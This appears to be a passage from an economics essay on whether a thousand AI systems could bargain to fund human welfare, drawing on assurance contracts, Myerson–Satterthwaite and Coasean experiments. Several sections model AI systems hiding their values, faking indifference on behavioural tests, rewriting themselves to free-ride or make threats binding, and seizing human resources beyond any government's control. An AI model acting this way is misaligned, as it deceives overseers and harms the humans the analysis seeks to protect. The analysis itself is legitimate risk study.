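In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagines a town that must build a dike six feet high to keep out a river. A lower dike is useless. The table shows what one resident gains or loses.

| What the resident does | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | −100 | 900 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 950 |

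The resident has a different reason to stay at home in each column. The work is wasted if too few others help, and the resident can enjoy the dike without working if enough do.

Suppose the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have gathered. A resident who turns up when too few others do then gets 0 instead of −100, because no work is wasted. But when enough others turn up, staying at home is still worth 50 more than helping. If the mayor instead promises to start only when every resident has turned up, the dike isn't built if anyone stays at home. Staying at home is then worth 0 instead of 950, and a resident can only gain by helping.

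The thousand systems could sign the same kind of contract, under which all give their unit or none does. A system that refused would lose its gain of 9. But a single refusal, for any reason, ends the deal. If each system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to sign because of a fault or a misjudgement, all thousand sign only 37% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100, they all sign about once in 23,000 attempts.

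Pessimism can also keep the contract from taking effect. A system that is sure another will refuse gains nothing by signing. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town with 25 residents, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If signing takes even a little effort, a pessimist has a reason not to sign. Forethought is less worried, because a system should sign if doing so has no downside and it sees any chance that all the others will sign.

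### When 900 signatures are enough

A contract that can take effect despite some refusals is less fragile, but it restores the incentive to free-ride. Forethought models a contract that takes effect if 90% of the parties sign, using the same numbers as the thousand-system example. If at least 900 systems sign, humans receive 900 units, which are worth 9 to every system. Each signer gives up its unit and so gains 8, while each non-signer gains 9. For simplicity, the model assumes that contributions beyond the 900th are wasted.

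A system's signature helps it only if exactly 899 of the other 999 sign. It is then pivotal and gains 8. If 900 or more of the others sign, its signature only loses it 1 unit. If fewer than 899 do, signing makes no difference. When every system signs with the same probability, that probability is an equilibrium if the possible gain and loss balance:

8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign)

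In the solution, each system signs with a probability of about 89.5%. Exactly 899 of the others then sign 3.7% of the time, and at least 900 sign 29.8% of the time. Counting all thousand systems, the contract takes effect about 33% of the time. Forethought's appendix gives the number of other systems as 899, but this is an error, since 899 systems can't produce 900 signatures. The published results are correct for 999 other systems.

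On average, humans would receive about 300 units, three times what they get from the stable group of 101 but less than a third of what the systems could provide. Each system's expected gain would be about 2.7 instead of 9.

Forethought also applies the model to 100 million parties. If each gives the shared good a weight of 0.1%, the contract takes effect 99% of the time. At a weight of 0.001%, a successful contract would still bring each party a benefit of 900 in return for 1, but it almost never succeeds. The appendix gives its chance as 0.001%, but the equation gives about 0.1%, so the appendix may show a probability of 0.001 mislabelled as a percentage. With so many parties, the chance that any one of them is pivotal is at most about 1 in 7,500. The chance of gaining 899 by being pivotal is therefore worth at most about 0.12, so a party that expects the contract to succeed does better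 by not signing.

Forethought concludes that assurance contracts usually fail for populations from thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are extremely large. But it uses a 90% threshold throughout, and the result for a thousand systems depends heavily on that choice. The same equation gives these figures for other thresholds.

| Signatures required | Chance that each system signs | Chance that the contract takes effect |
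|---|---|---|
| 800 | 78% | 12% |
| 900 | 89.5% | 33% |
| 950 | 95% | 55% |
| 990 | 99.2% | 86% |

A higher threshold works better because each system is more likely to be pivotal. Requiring 990 signatures also leaves room for accidents. About seven or eight systems refuse on purpose in equilibrium, and if a few others accidentally fail to sign, the rest have less reason to refuse. So when the systems' values are known and equal, the trade-off between fragility and free riding is milder than the 90% example suggests.

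The systems could also agree on who signs instead of leaving it to chance. Tabarrok shows that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number to sign, as it was for exactly three systems to attend the sea-wall meeting. A hub could publish a list of 900 names, and each listed system would gain 8 by signing. But the contract would again depend on every listed system signing.

All of this assumes the drafter knows whom to ask. Suppose 20 of the thousand systems don't care about humans. A drafter who knows this can leave them out and ask the other 980, but one who doesn't may require 990 signatures when at most 980 systems would sign.

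### Paying signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which each signer pays $80 for a public good worth $100 to them. Suppose the contract needs everyone's signature. A person who signs gains $20 if all the others sign and receives the bonus if someone else refuses, while a person who refuses gets nothing in either case. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do, so expecting others to refuse is no longer a reason not to sign. If everyone sees this, they all sign and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

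The entrepreneur could charge almost the full $100, but Tabarrok expects competition among entrepreneurs to bring the price down to cost. If the contract needs fewer than all the signatures, signing is no longer always the best choice, because a party that expects enough others to sign can refuse and enjoy the good for free.

Forethought thinks the bonus helps little. Under a unanimous contract, the parties already had good reason to sign, and the deal still fails if one of them makes a mistake. Under a 90% contract, parties refuse because they hope others will provide the good, but the bonus rewards them only if nobody provides it. The bonus also has to be small compared with the contributions, or the sponsor would do more good by spending the money directly on the public good.

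The thousand-system example supports this view. Suppose an outside sponsor promises each signer 0.1 units if the 900-signature contract fails. The chance that the contract takes effect rises from 33% to about 42%, but the sponsor must pay almost 90 units whenever it fails. The improved chance is worth less than 1 unit to any one of the thousand systems, so none of them would act as sponsor. If the sponsor tries to recover the bonuses by charging signers more when the contract succeeds, the chance rises by less than one percentage point, because the higher price discourages signing almost as much as the bonus encourages it. Quadratic funding, in which a sponsor attracts donors by adding to their donations, also needs outside money, and Forethought doubts that anyone would supply it without taxes.

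### What the miner and the buyer conceal

Hidden values can prevent a deal even between two parties with no free riding. Suppose the miner in the valley example has the right to dig, and a single representative of the others offers to pay it to stop. Only the miner knows what the mine is worth to it, and only the representative knows what the valley is worth to the others. Each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 unit.

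They agree to name their prices at the same moment. If the representative's offer is at least as high as the miner's demand, they settle halfway between the two, and otherwise the miner digs. Each has a reason to adjust its price in its own favor. For example, a miner who demands more gets more if the deal goes through. In equilibrium, a miner with a value of *m* demands ⅔*m* + ¼, and a representative with a value of *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12.

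If the mine is worth 0.4 and the valley is worth 0.6, sparing the valley produces a gain of 0.2. But the miner demands 0.52 and the representative offers 0.48, so the miner digs. They agree only when the valley is worth at least 0.25 more than the mine. The valley is worth more than the mine 50% of the time, but they spare it 28% of the time.

No other procedure would do better on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when it is uncertain which side values the object more, no voluntary bargaining procedure can produce every worthwhile deal without outside money. To make honesty the best choice for both sides, the rules would have to reward each with the whole gain from the deal. The deal creates only half the money needed for this, so an outsider would have to supply the other half. In the valley example, this subsidy would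 average a sixth of a unit.

The loss is moderate in this case. The price-naming procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the least valuable.

The theorem has several assumptions, and an efficient deal may be possible without them:

- The two values are independent, so a party learns nothing about the other's value from its own.
- The two ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible. If the mine could be worth only 1 or 4, and the valley only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would produce every worthwhile deal.
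- The parties don't mind risk, and a unit of payment is worth the same to them however much they have. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if aversion to risk is strong enough.
- One side holds the whole right at the start. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, discuss earlier work showing that more evenly divided ownership can make efficient bargaining possible.

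Economists often call this obstacle a transaction cost, as Figueroa (2026) does in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. It is one only in the broad sense of the term, because the miner could still exaggerate even if messages were free.

### Hidden values in large groups

Concealment does more damage in a large group. In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) explain that those who would gain from a change understate their gains in order to pay less, and those who would lose exaggerate their losses in order to receive more. The only reason to be honest is that a lie might stop a change the liar wants. This reason weakens as the group grows, because each party's answer becomes less likely to affect the decision.

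An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose some AI systems are considering building a nature reserve for humans that costs half a unit per system. Each system is equally likely to value the reserve at 2 units or at nothing, and only that system knows which. The average value is 1 unit per system, twice the cost. The table compares how often the reserve is worth building with how often it would be built under the best possible voluntary procedure.

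| Systems | Chance that the reserve is worth building | Highest chance that they build it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 1.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than one in a trillion |

A system that doesn't care about the reserve will not pay for it, so those that do would have to pay about 1 unit each. Any of them could save that unit by claiming not to care. The procedure can discourage this by building the reserve only when unusually many systems say they care, which makes each answer more likely to determine whether the reserve is built. In this example, the systems can cover the cost only if, on average, at least 62.5% of them care in the cases where they build. A share that high is common with ten systems but practically never occurs with a thousand, of which about 500 usually care.

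In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each party privately knows what a yes is worth to it, and the values are independent. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under very mild conditions, the chance of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

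In markets for private goods such as wheat, by contrast, Segal and Whinston note that the loss from hidden values shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because no trader can do much to move the price. A party in a large group sharing a public good also has little influence, but it gets the good whether or not it pays.

The same problem limits dominant assurance contracts. Suppose each party's value for a public good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Tabarrok found that the entrepreneur does best to require signatures from about half the parties, so the contract succeeds about half the time. He also claimed that the entrepreneur's profit grows in proportion to the number of parties. The LessWrong forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* corrects this to the square root of that number, and Tabarrok's own profit formula supports the correction.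 The entrepreneur can expect to raise about 2 with 100 parties and a good worth about 50 in total, and about 20 with 10,000 parties and a good worth about 5,000. A commenter on the post who has published on these contracts added that the failure bonus does not increase the profit.

### When large numbers help

How far these results apply to AI systems depends on how the cost and value of human welfare change as the number of systems grows. The reserve example is the unfavourable case, in which the total cost rises with the number of systems while the value to each system stays the same.

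If the cost is fixed, having more parties can help. In the LessWrong post's example, about 2,500 parties would raise an expected 10 units, enough for a sea wall that costs 10. Keeping humans alive may be a good of this sort, if it takes as small a share of all resources as Christiano and Greenblatt suggested.

The thousand-system example is different because each additional system brings another unit that could go to humans. A full deal is worth 10 to each of 1,000 systems, but 100 to each of 10,000. The deal's value to each system grows in proportion to the number of systems, while each system's chance of being pivotal falls only with the square root of that number. So at a weight of 1%, Forethought's 90% contract succeeds 33% of the time with 1,000 systems and about 81% of the time with 10,000. Mailath and Postlewaite's fall to zero therefore may not apply to systems with linear preferences,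 even if they hide their values. But a thousand systems are too few to benefit much from this effect.

The assumption of independent values may also fail. AI systems that learned from similar data could have similar values, and a system that cares about humans would then have reason to think that others do too. A drafter could offer each system a bet on the others' answers that only a system with that belief would accept, and infer the system's values from whether it accepts. Economists have shown that even a slight correlation between values can make almost any decision rule workable in this way.

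Lehrer and Neeman doubt that such bets would work in large groups, because the drafter would need to know exactly which beliefs go with which values and how each party's values relate to every other party's. They expect this to take too much effort in practice, and they prove that procedures which ignore the parties' identities fail in large groups. Their proof allows neighbours to have similar values, but not an unknown common cause that shifts everyone's values at once. Shared training data could be such a cause. With a thousand AI systems, tracking whose values are similar might take little effort.

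### Proving what a system values

AI systems might be able to remove the problem by proving their values to one another. According to the LessWrong post, artificial general intelligence might do better with these contracts because it could predict other agents' preferences and read open-source agents' code. If every system's values are known, the theorems about hidden values no longer apply. Lehrer and Neeman write that when values are common knowledge, it is not difficult to devise payments that make everyone better off, if such payments exist.

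The systems would not have to prove their exact weights. The LessWrong post shows that a dominant assurance contract works well if each party's value is known to exceed some minimum. If values lie between $1 and $2, for example, the entrepreneur can charge everyone just under $1 and all will sign. For the thousand systems, the equivalent minimum is low: if each is known to give human welfare a weight of at least 0.2%, a deal in which all give their unit is worth at least 2 units to each, so a unanimous contract benefits them all. The possibility that some systems give it a weight below 0.1% ruins the contract, because others can then pretend to be among them.

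A system that cares about humans might refuse to let others inspect it, since proof of its concern would bring a request to pay. But a system that doesn't care would prove its indifference in order to be excused. The contract's drafter could therefore require a signature from every system that has not proved its indifference. This would include a caring system that refused inspection, and if it also refused to sign, the deal it wanted would fail.

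Such proofs may not be possible. The preferences of an AI system that learned from data may be spread over billions of numbers, with no line of code that specifies how much it cares about humans. Behavioural tests show only how the system acts while being tested, and a system that expects to pay if it seems to care has a reason to act indifferent. Fake identities are a problem here too, since a system could present an indifferent copy of itself for inspection.

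### Systems that stop caring

A system could free ride even if proofs were perfect. Forethought points out that a system that expects to be asked to pay could alter itself to stop caring about humans. It could then prove that it has nothing to gain from the deal, and a sensible drafter would leave it out.

By the system's original values, this is a good move if the others still make the deal, because it then gains 9.99 instead of the 9 it would gain by signing. It would not have to stop caring completely, because at a weight of 0.09% the full deal would be worth only 0.9 to it, less than the unit it would give up.

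Every system that cares about humans has the same incentive. If they all act on it, no system will still want the deal. Better inspection makes this problem worse. It also makes things worse when a system makes its refusal to contribute permanent.

A system that refuses still cares about humans, so its weight still counts when the systems decide whether provision is efficient. If it instead changes its values so that it stops caring, that weight is lost. If 900 of the thousand systems do this, the remaining weights add up to exactly 1, and the systems have nothing to gain from providing for humans, however well they bargain.

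The change would also have a downside for the system. Once it no longer cares about humans, it might flood a village to gain a thousandth of a unit. By its original values, that is a bad trade if the flood does humans more harm than a tenth of a unit of spending would undo. A system that expects to make many such decisions could lose more than the 0.99 it hoped to gain. It might avoid this by removing its wish to help humans and adding a rule against harming them directly.

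Forethought considers a remedy in which the drafter commits in advance to ask every system that has ever cared about humans, and to cancel the deal if any of them refuses. A system that altered itself would then refuse and, by its original values, lose the 9 it could have had, so it would do better to stay as it was. But the drafter would have to check each system's past values as well as its present ones, and each system has a reason to hide or falsify its records. Because every system must agree, an accident or an enemy that changed one system's values could also end the deal.

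The remedy works only if the drafter commits first. A system that knows the drafter has already made a binding commitment does better to give way. But if the system has already altered itself and proved it, the drafter does better to leave that system out, just as the other 999 did better to go ahead without a system that had made its refusal permanent.

Each side therefore gains by committing first, which creates what Forethought calls a commitment race. A system could alter itself before anyone had proposed a contract because it expected that someone would. A drafter would then have to announce the rule even earlier, perhaps before knowing which systems exist or what they value. If both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, the deal collapses and humans get nothing.

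Forethought suspects the problem may have no solution, which is one reason it prefers government funding. It spent less time on contracts with several rounds, such as those in Okada's model, and thinks one of them might work. A failed first round would show who had been willing to sign, as Tabarrok notes, but parties that foresaw this might refuse to sign then. Further rounds also could not win back a system that had already stopped caring, because it would have nothing to gain from a new agreement.

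## Property rights and enforcement among AI systems

Every contract described so far assumes that a system keeps a unit it has until it chooses to give it away, and that the other parties can hold a system to its promises. These are the defined and enforced rights in the optimistic argument's fifth premise.

Providing for human welfare involves two bargains among AI systems, and property rights play a different role in each. In the first, systems agree not to harm humans, which means leaving their farmland and power supply alone and keeping the climate fit for them. In the second, systems agree to supply what humans lack, such as medicine or new housing. Humans who own their farmland can protect it by refusing to sell, as long as somebody enforces their title. But owning farmland doesn't produce medicine, so systems that want humans to have medicine must still settle who pays for it, unless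 humans own enough to buy it themselves.

### Who has to pay whom

Suppose an AI system could earn 3 units from a piece of land where humans live. The humans would not leave for less than 5 units, and they would spend all their savings to stay. Assume the systems' concern for these people is too weak to affect the result.

| Starting right | Humans have saved 4 units | Humans have saved 2 units |
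|---|---|---|
| Humans may refuse to leave | They keep the land and 4 units | They keep the land and 2 units |
| Any system may take the land | They keep the land and have at most 1 unit left | They lose the land and keep 2 units |

If humans hold the entitlement to the land, the system has to buy them out, and its best offer of 3 units is too low. If the system is free to take the land, the humans must pay it at least 3 units not to. They can do this if they have 4 units, though it uses up most of their savings, but if they have only 2, the system takes the land.

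All four outcomes are efficient. Even in the worst one, the system would lose 3 units by returning the land, and the humans have only 2 to offer.

Humans may sell the entitlement that protects them. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. He also mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. This makes humans more reluctant to sell the rights they start with, even when bargaining is perfect. An AI agent acting for them might treat this tendency as a bias and correct it, and Krier leaves open whether it should.

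A right can also be weaker than the power to refuse. Segal and Whinston distinguish property rules, under which an owner may turn down any price, from liability rules, under which another party may cause harm but must pay damages. A liability rule has an advantage for something like the climate, because a system that only owes damages needs nobody's permission. If every human could veto every power station, each could hold out for a huge payment.

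Suppose a household and an AI system each value a plot of land at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and they can't bargain. If the household owns the plot outright, the land is worth 0.5 on average to whoever uses it. If the system may take the plot by paying damages of 0.5, it does so only when it values the land at more than 0.5, and the average rises to 0.625. Always giving the land to whoever values it more would yield 0.667. Segal and Whinston find that 0.5, the average harm to the victim, is also the best level of damages when the two can bargain but keep their values private.

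Under this rule, a household that values its home at 0.9 still loses it for 0.5. The rule protects humans only if somebody can make the AI system pay, since otherwise the system can take the land without paying.

### Payment for not doing harm

A right to harm is valuable even to a system that gains nothing from the harm. Suppose one of the thousand systems has no interest in the valley, and flooding it would take 1 unit of work. The other 999 systems value the welfare of the people there at 9.99 units in total. The system can demand 5 units for leaving the valley dry if it is free to flood it, but it can't demand anything if flooding is prohibited and someone enforces the prohibition.

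The other systems might refuse to pay, since carrying out the threat would leave the threatening system about 1 unit worse off. But that system could make the threat binding by rewriting its own code. The others could then adopt a rule of never paying for threats. They would have to distinguish systems making threats from systems that really want to dig a mine, and a system that only wants the payment will claim that the valley is full of ore. Applying Coase's exclusion of spending "solely to establish a claim" therefore requires someone to judge a system's motives and enforce that judgement.

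Paying one system not to dig also doesn't stop another from digging. Suppose ten systems are each free to dig the mine, which is worth 3 units to whichever of them gets it. The remaining 990 systems value the valley at 9.9 units in total. If they pay off the ten one at a time, the valley stays in danger until the last one agrees. By then the last system is the only one still free to dig, so it will want about 3 units. If each of the ten holds out for what the last could get, the total is about 30 units, three times the valley's value to the payers.

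A single contract that binds all ten systems or none could be much cheaper. Without it, each system has a one-in-ten chance of getting the mine. That chance is worth 0.3 units, so about 3 units in total might satisfy all ten. But the contract has to cover every system that could ever dig, because a system built next year could demand its own payment, and so could a copy of one that has already taken the money.

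The payments could draw in new claimants. *Pricing of Pollution* describes the economist Tybout's argument that paying polluters to stop and charging them for their pollution lead to different total profits, and so to different behaviour in the long run. Medema's closed group of rights holders would exclude new claimants, but keeping the group closed would take a lot of enforcement when AI systems can copy themselves.

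If humans hold the entitlement instead, they owe nothing, no matter how many systems might dig. They can refuse all ten, but they still need someone to stop a system that digs anyway.

### Two factories and a laundry

Who holds the right at the start can also determine whether a deal lasts. In Aivazian and Callen's example, factories A and B pollute a laundry, C. Total profit is highest when both factories close and the laundry earns $40,000.

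If the laundry has a right to clean air, this arrangement is stable. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) explains that smoke from both factories would cost the laundry $16,000, cutting its earnings to $24,000. The factories can make at most $15,000 together, so they can't afford to buy the laundry's permission.

If the factories have a right to pollute, the laundry must pay them to close, and some pair can do better by leaving the agreement no matter how the three divide the $40,000. In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, his 1981 reply to Aivazian and Callen, Coase traced what happens when each new pair splits its gain equally.

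| Agreement in force | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 |
| B and C leave together | $3,000 | $10,125 | $25,875 |
| C leaves B for A | $4,062.50 | $8,000 | $26,937.50 |
| A leaves C for B | $5,531.25 | $9,468.75 | $24,000 |

After the last step, B and C can again do better together, and the cycle continues. Coase did not dispute the arithmetic. He calculated that if the firms went on like this, their average earnings would settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, so each would do worse than under the original deal. He suggested adding penalties to that deal so that no firm would gain by leaving it. A factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry made a separate agreement with one factory, it would pay the other $20,000.

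Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) add that Aivazian and Callen had not shown that bargaining fails, because the theory makes no prediction when every deal is unstable. That is a fair point about the theorem, but humans whose homes depend on one particular deal still have little assurance that it will last.

Suppose two AI systems run plants that overheat a river, and humans farm downstream. If the humans own the river, they need no deal. If the systems are free to heat it, the humans have to pay both to stop, and either system may later find a better arrangement with the other. Coase's penalties for breaking an agreement would help only if the system that broke it actually paid, and human farmers could hardly collect a $10,000 penalty from a system much stronger than they are.

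In Guzzini and Palestrini's version, the firms may break any agreement, but each breach makes a firm look less reliable, which makes its later deals more expensive. If this loss of reputation is large enough, the three-way deal holds once the firms have made it. Guzzini and Palestrini don't claim that the firms will reach the deal, and their result applies only to this example. Other transaction costs can make deals among all three even harder to sustain. Aivazian and Callen showed in 2003 that this happens if the cost of forming a group rises faster than its membership.

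### Resources that the systems own together

In the thousand-system example, a system benefits from staying out of the bargain because it still owns its unit and can spend it as it likes. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) conclude that parties can avoid this kind of free riding if they do not own all their actions. When an action requires an asset, it may be efficient for the group to own that asset collectively.

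For the thousand systems, this could mean holding all 1,000 units in a common pool and deciding by majority vote how to spend them. A system saves nothing by not voting, since its share is already in the pool. If the majority gives everything to humans, each system gets a benefit of 10. If it divides the pool equally, each gets 1. The systems would therefore vote to give everything to humans, who would receive 1,000 units instead of the 101 they get from the stable group of individual owners. A few faulty votes would not change this result, though they would wreck a unanimous contract.

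Majority rule is also risky, because a bare majority could vote to split the pool among its own members. With a thousand systems, 501 of them would get about 2 units each from such a split, far less than the 10 they each get from helping humans. With 150 systems at the same 1% weight, giving everything to humans is worth only 1.5 units to each, while a majority of 76 could take almost 2 units each. Humans would then get nothing, although a deal for them would still benefit every system. So under majority rule *nw* > 1 is no longer enough, and humans need *nw* to be above about 2 unless the rules forbid a majority from splitting the pool among its members.

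It is also hard to see how the systems would come to own things together. A system that already owns a unit gains 0.99 by keeping it while the others pool theirs, which is the original problem again. Collective ownership would have to exist from the start, which might be feasible for resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of the sunlight in space, or for assets that humans give to a group of systems on condition that they manage them jointly.

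Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, work out when joint ownership gives business partners the best incentives to cooperate, taking into account the cost of renegotiating. A vote on how to use pooled resources is enforceable only if no member can take them for itself. If one system physically controls a solar array in orbit, joint ownership lasts only as long as the others can make that system share the power.

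### The state in Krier's proposal

Krier's case for bargaining with low transaction costs still requires someone to define and enforce rights. He says bargaining can start from either a right to make noise or a right to quiet, but the choice affects who ends up richer. He therefore calls the starting allocation "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". AI agents can make this choice explicit and easier to contest, but they cannot make it for a society. He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and change them through democratic politics.

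He also wants basic property rights and contract enforcement to stay fixed, since people would not invest if everything they owned were always open to renegotiation. Noise limits and parking rules could change constantly.

The state has to enforce these agreements. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents for driving down their street and the company then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it. The state must also forbid some acts, however much someone offers to pay for them. Krier writes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with". A system that threatens to kill humans unless others pay would surely fall under the same prohibition.

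This is a coherent answer for a society in which humans govern and the state is stronger than anyone it judges. The thousand systems don't live in such a society. If they hold most of the resources and no human government can overrule them, they would make any collective choice about rights, and their agreement might leave humans out. The economist Holcombe describes an elite as the people who face low transaction costs in the negotiations that determine public policy. They can bargain among themselves for policies that benefit them, often while making others worse off. AI systems that negotiate in milliseconds would fit this description very well, and humans would be among those their policies could harm.

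Krier expects the state to become gradually automated. If AI systems come to run the courts and the police, humans will have to rely on some systems to restrain others, or to restrain themselves.

Bargaining may need enforcement more than clear ownership. Bar-Gill and Engel (2015), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, claim that the Coase theorem does not require perfect property rights. Even if they are right, parties without clear rights still need enforceable contracts.

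### Promises by those who hold power

The political Coase theorem extends Coase's reasoning to governments. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, defines it as the claim that, without transaction costs, parties should agree on efficient policies no matter how bargaining power is distributed. If the theorem holds, a dictator who could make the country richer would do so in return for a share of the gain.

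The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that Coasean bargaining fails in politics because those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. A contract between two shopkeepers holds because a court can punish whoever breaks it, but no court can punish a sovereign, so a sovereign can break any contract it has signed.

Suppose humans could spend 2 units enlarging a power station, which would then produce 10 more. The strongest AI system nearby promises to take only 4 of these. If it keeps its word, the humans and the system each gain 4. But once the station is running, the system can take all 10, leaving the humans with a loss of 2. The humans can foresee this, so they don't build, and each side misses a gain of 4. Easier negotiation would not help, since the two already agree on what would be best.

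Paying the system to give up its power is also hard to enforce. If the humans pay in instalments, the system can't make them keep paying once it has disarmed, so it has reason to refuse the offer. If they pay everything in advance, it can keep both the money and its power.

Krier raises Acemoglu's argument against his own proposal and calls it "a tricky challenge". He replies that agents would leave a public record of who owns what and at what price, which would make seizure politically damaging, and that automated audits and monitoring of officials would make abuses of power harder to hide. This may work against a government that needs votes, taxes or loans. But a system that can take what it wants loses nothing from public disapproval alone. Exposure would deter it only if someone who learned of the theft could act, and among the strongest AI systems, only the other systems could.

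### Systems that enforce the deal on one another

An optimist can reply to Acemoglu that the thousand systems don't need a sovereign. None of them is strong enough to dictate to the rest, so the others could restrain any system that broke the deal. How well this would work depends on what the system did and to whom.

AI systems can enforce their property rights against one another through their ability to do damage. Suppose three equally strong systems own 1 unit each, and any two can overpower the third. A pair that attacks would have 3 units to share instead of 2, minus whatever the fighting destroys. If it destroys more than 1 unit, no pair gains by attacking, and the three can live side by side without a judge or police.

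Humans who can do little damage get little protection from this. Suppose they also own 1 unit and could destroy only 0.1 of it by resisting. If the three systems take the rest and share it equally, each gains 0.3 and loses 0.01 through its concern for the humans. A system that tried to keep it all might alarm the other two, since it would become stronger than either of them. But they could prevent this by demanding their shares, without returning anything to the humans.

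The systems might still prefer a rule that protects all owners, including humans, if each fears that it could one day become weak. In the example, a system would give up the 0.29 it gains from robbing humans if the rule also removed a risk of more than 29% of later losing its own unit the same way. However, the systems could easily write a rule that protects weak systems but not humans, since the two are not hard to tell apart, and that would remove this reason to protect humans.

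Another difficulty with promises to give resources to humans is that someone has to put in the effort to punish a system that stops giving. Suppose the thousand systems each receive a new unit every year and have all promised to give it to humans. If one starts keeping its unit, the other 999 each lose 0.01 a year, or 9.99 in total. Forcing it to resume would take 5 units of effort once. That is well worth it for the group, but a system acting alone would use 5 units to recover 0.01 a year for itself. Enforcement is therefore also a public good, which every system would prefer another to provide.

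The other AI systems could let the enforcer keep whatever it seizes. The seizures would then cover the resources spent on policing, but strong systems would have a reason to falsely accuse weak ones of breaches.

The systems could instead threaten to stop giving altogether if any one of them stops. A system that cheated would gain 0.99 in the first year and lose 9 in every year after that, so the threat would deter any system that cared much about the future. They could carry it out without fighting. But each of the other 999 would give up 8.99 a year that it could have had if they had kept giving without the cheat. The punishment would also fall mainly on the humans, who would lose everything they were due because one system had kept a thousandth of it.

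Reputation avoids some of these problems. A system protects itself by refusing to deal with a known cheat, so it needs no reward for refusing. If the systems trade with one another every day, a cheat that is shut out could lose far more than the 0.99 it saved. This is the mechanism in Guzzini and Palestrini's model, and it is a better argument for optimism than mutual punishment. But reputation protects humans only if a system that breaks its promise about them seems likely to break its promises to other systems too. If a system with a long record of honest trade had cheated only on its contributions to humans, its partners might not mind very much.

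AI systems may also have a way around Acemoglu's problem that no human ruler has. A system that can rewrite its own code could make itself unable to seize what humans own. It would have to prove that it had made the change, that it had no unaltered copy elsewhere, and that any successor it built would carry the same restriction. Even then, a system has reason to bind itself only while others can withhold something it wants, so humans would have to get the commitment before the system could take such things without their consent.

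## What experiments and real bargains show

In a laboratory, the experimenter can provide the enforcement that AI systems might lack. Subjects sign an agreement, the experimenter pays each of them the agreed amount, and nobody can seize another's money. Experiments on the Coase theorem therefore largely assume the fifth premise and test whether people make efficient deals when it holds.

### Two students and a payoff chart

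Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the best-known of these experiments in 1982. McAdams (1998) describes the design in a review of experiments relevant to law. Two students, A and B, sat in a room with a chart of numbers, each with different payoffs for the two of them. A coin flip made one of them the controller, who could choose any number on the chart.

| Number | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
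|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If the controller ignored the other student, A would choose number 6 and B would choose number 0, although number 1 has the highest combined payoff. But the students could talk, and the other student could offer the controller a side payment. If A is the controller, B can offer $8 for choosing number 1. A then ends up with $12 instead of $11, and B with $2 instead of nothing. If B is the controller, A can offer $3 for the same choice, which leaves B with $13 instead of $12 and A with $1 instead of nothing. Number 1 is the efficient choice whoever wins the coin flip, just as the herd in Coase's example stays the same size regardless of who is liable.

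Nearly all the pairs chose it. Hoffman and Spitzer then made bargaining harder by adding a third student or by showing students only their own payoffs, which they could still tell each other.

| Group | Groups that reached the highest total |
|---|---|
| Two students who see all payoffs | 23 of 24 |
| Two students who see only their own | 19 of 20 |
| Three students who see all payoffs | 27 of 29 |
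| Three students who see only their own, one controller | 19 of 21 |
| Three students who see only their own, two controllers | 9 of 15 |

In the last of these conditions, each controller chose a number and the lower number applied, so both controllers had to agree. This was the only condition in which a large share of the groups failed. A bargain over the atmosphere has a similar structure if any one of several AI systems can spoil the air for everyone.

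Hoffman and Spitzer did not check what students would have chosen without a chance to bargain. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee partly filled that gap in 1985 with a similar game. When they banned side payments, none of 12 decisions reached the highest total. When they allowed side payments, 15 of 17 decisions reached it with one controller, as did 33 of 34 with joint controllers who risked a poor outcome if they failed to agree. Talking was apparently not enough unless the students could also pay each other.

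Some of this success may reflect fairness more than Coasean self-interest. Two students who split the $14 equally get $7 each, although the controller could have taken $11 or $12 without a deal. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2020), in *Applications of the Coase Theorem*, note that the original design could not separate a preference for fairness from a preference for efficiency. They also cite a review of seven experimental papers, which found that people tend to choose fair outcomes over efficient ones when playing for small sums, and move towards efficient outcomes as the sums grow.

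AI systems may have no such sense of fairness, but they would not need one to reach a deal in this game, because the controller gains by accepting a good offer and the other student gains by making one. The two-party results are reasonable evidence that capable, self-interested parties would also find the efficient deal when each knows what the other wants and someone enforces the contract.

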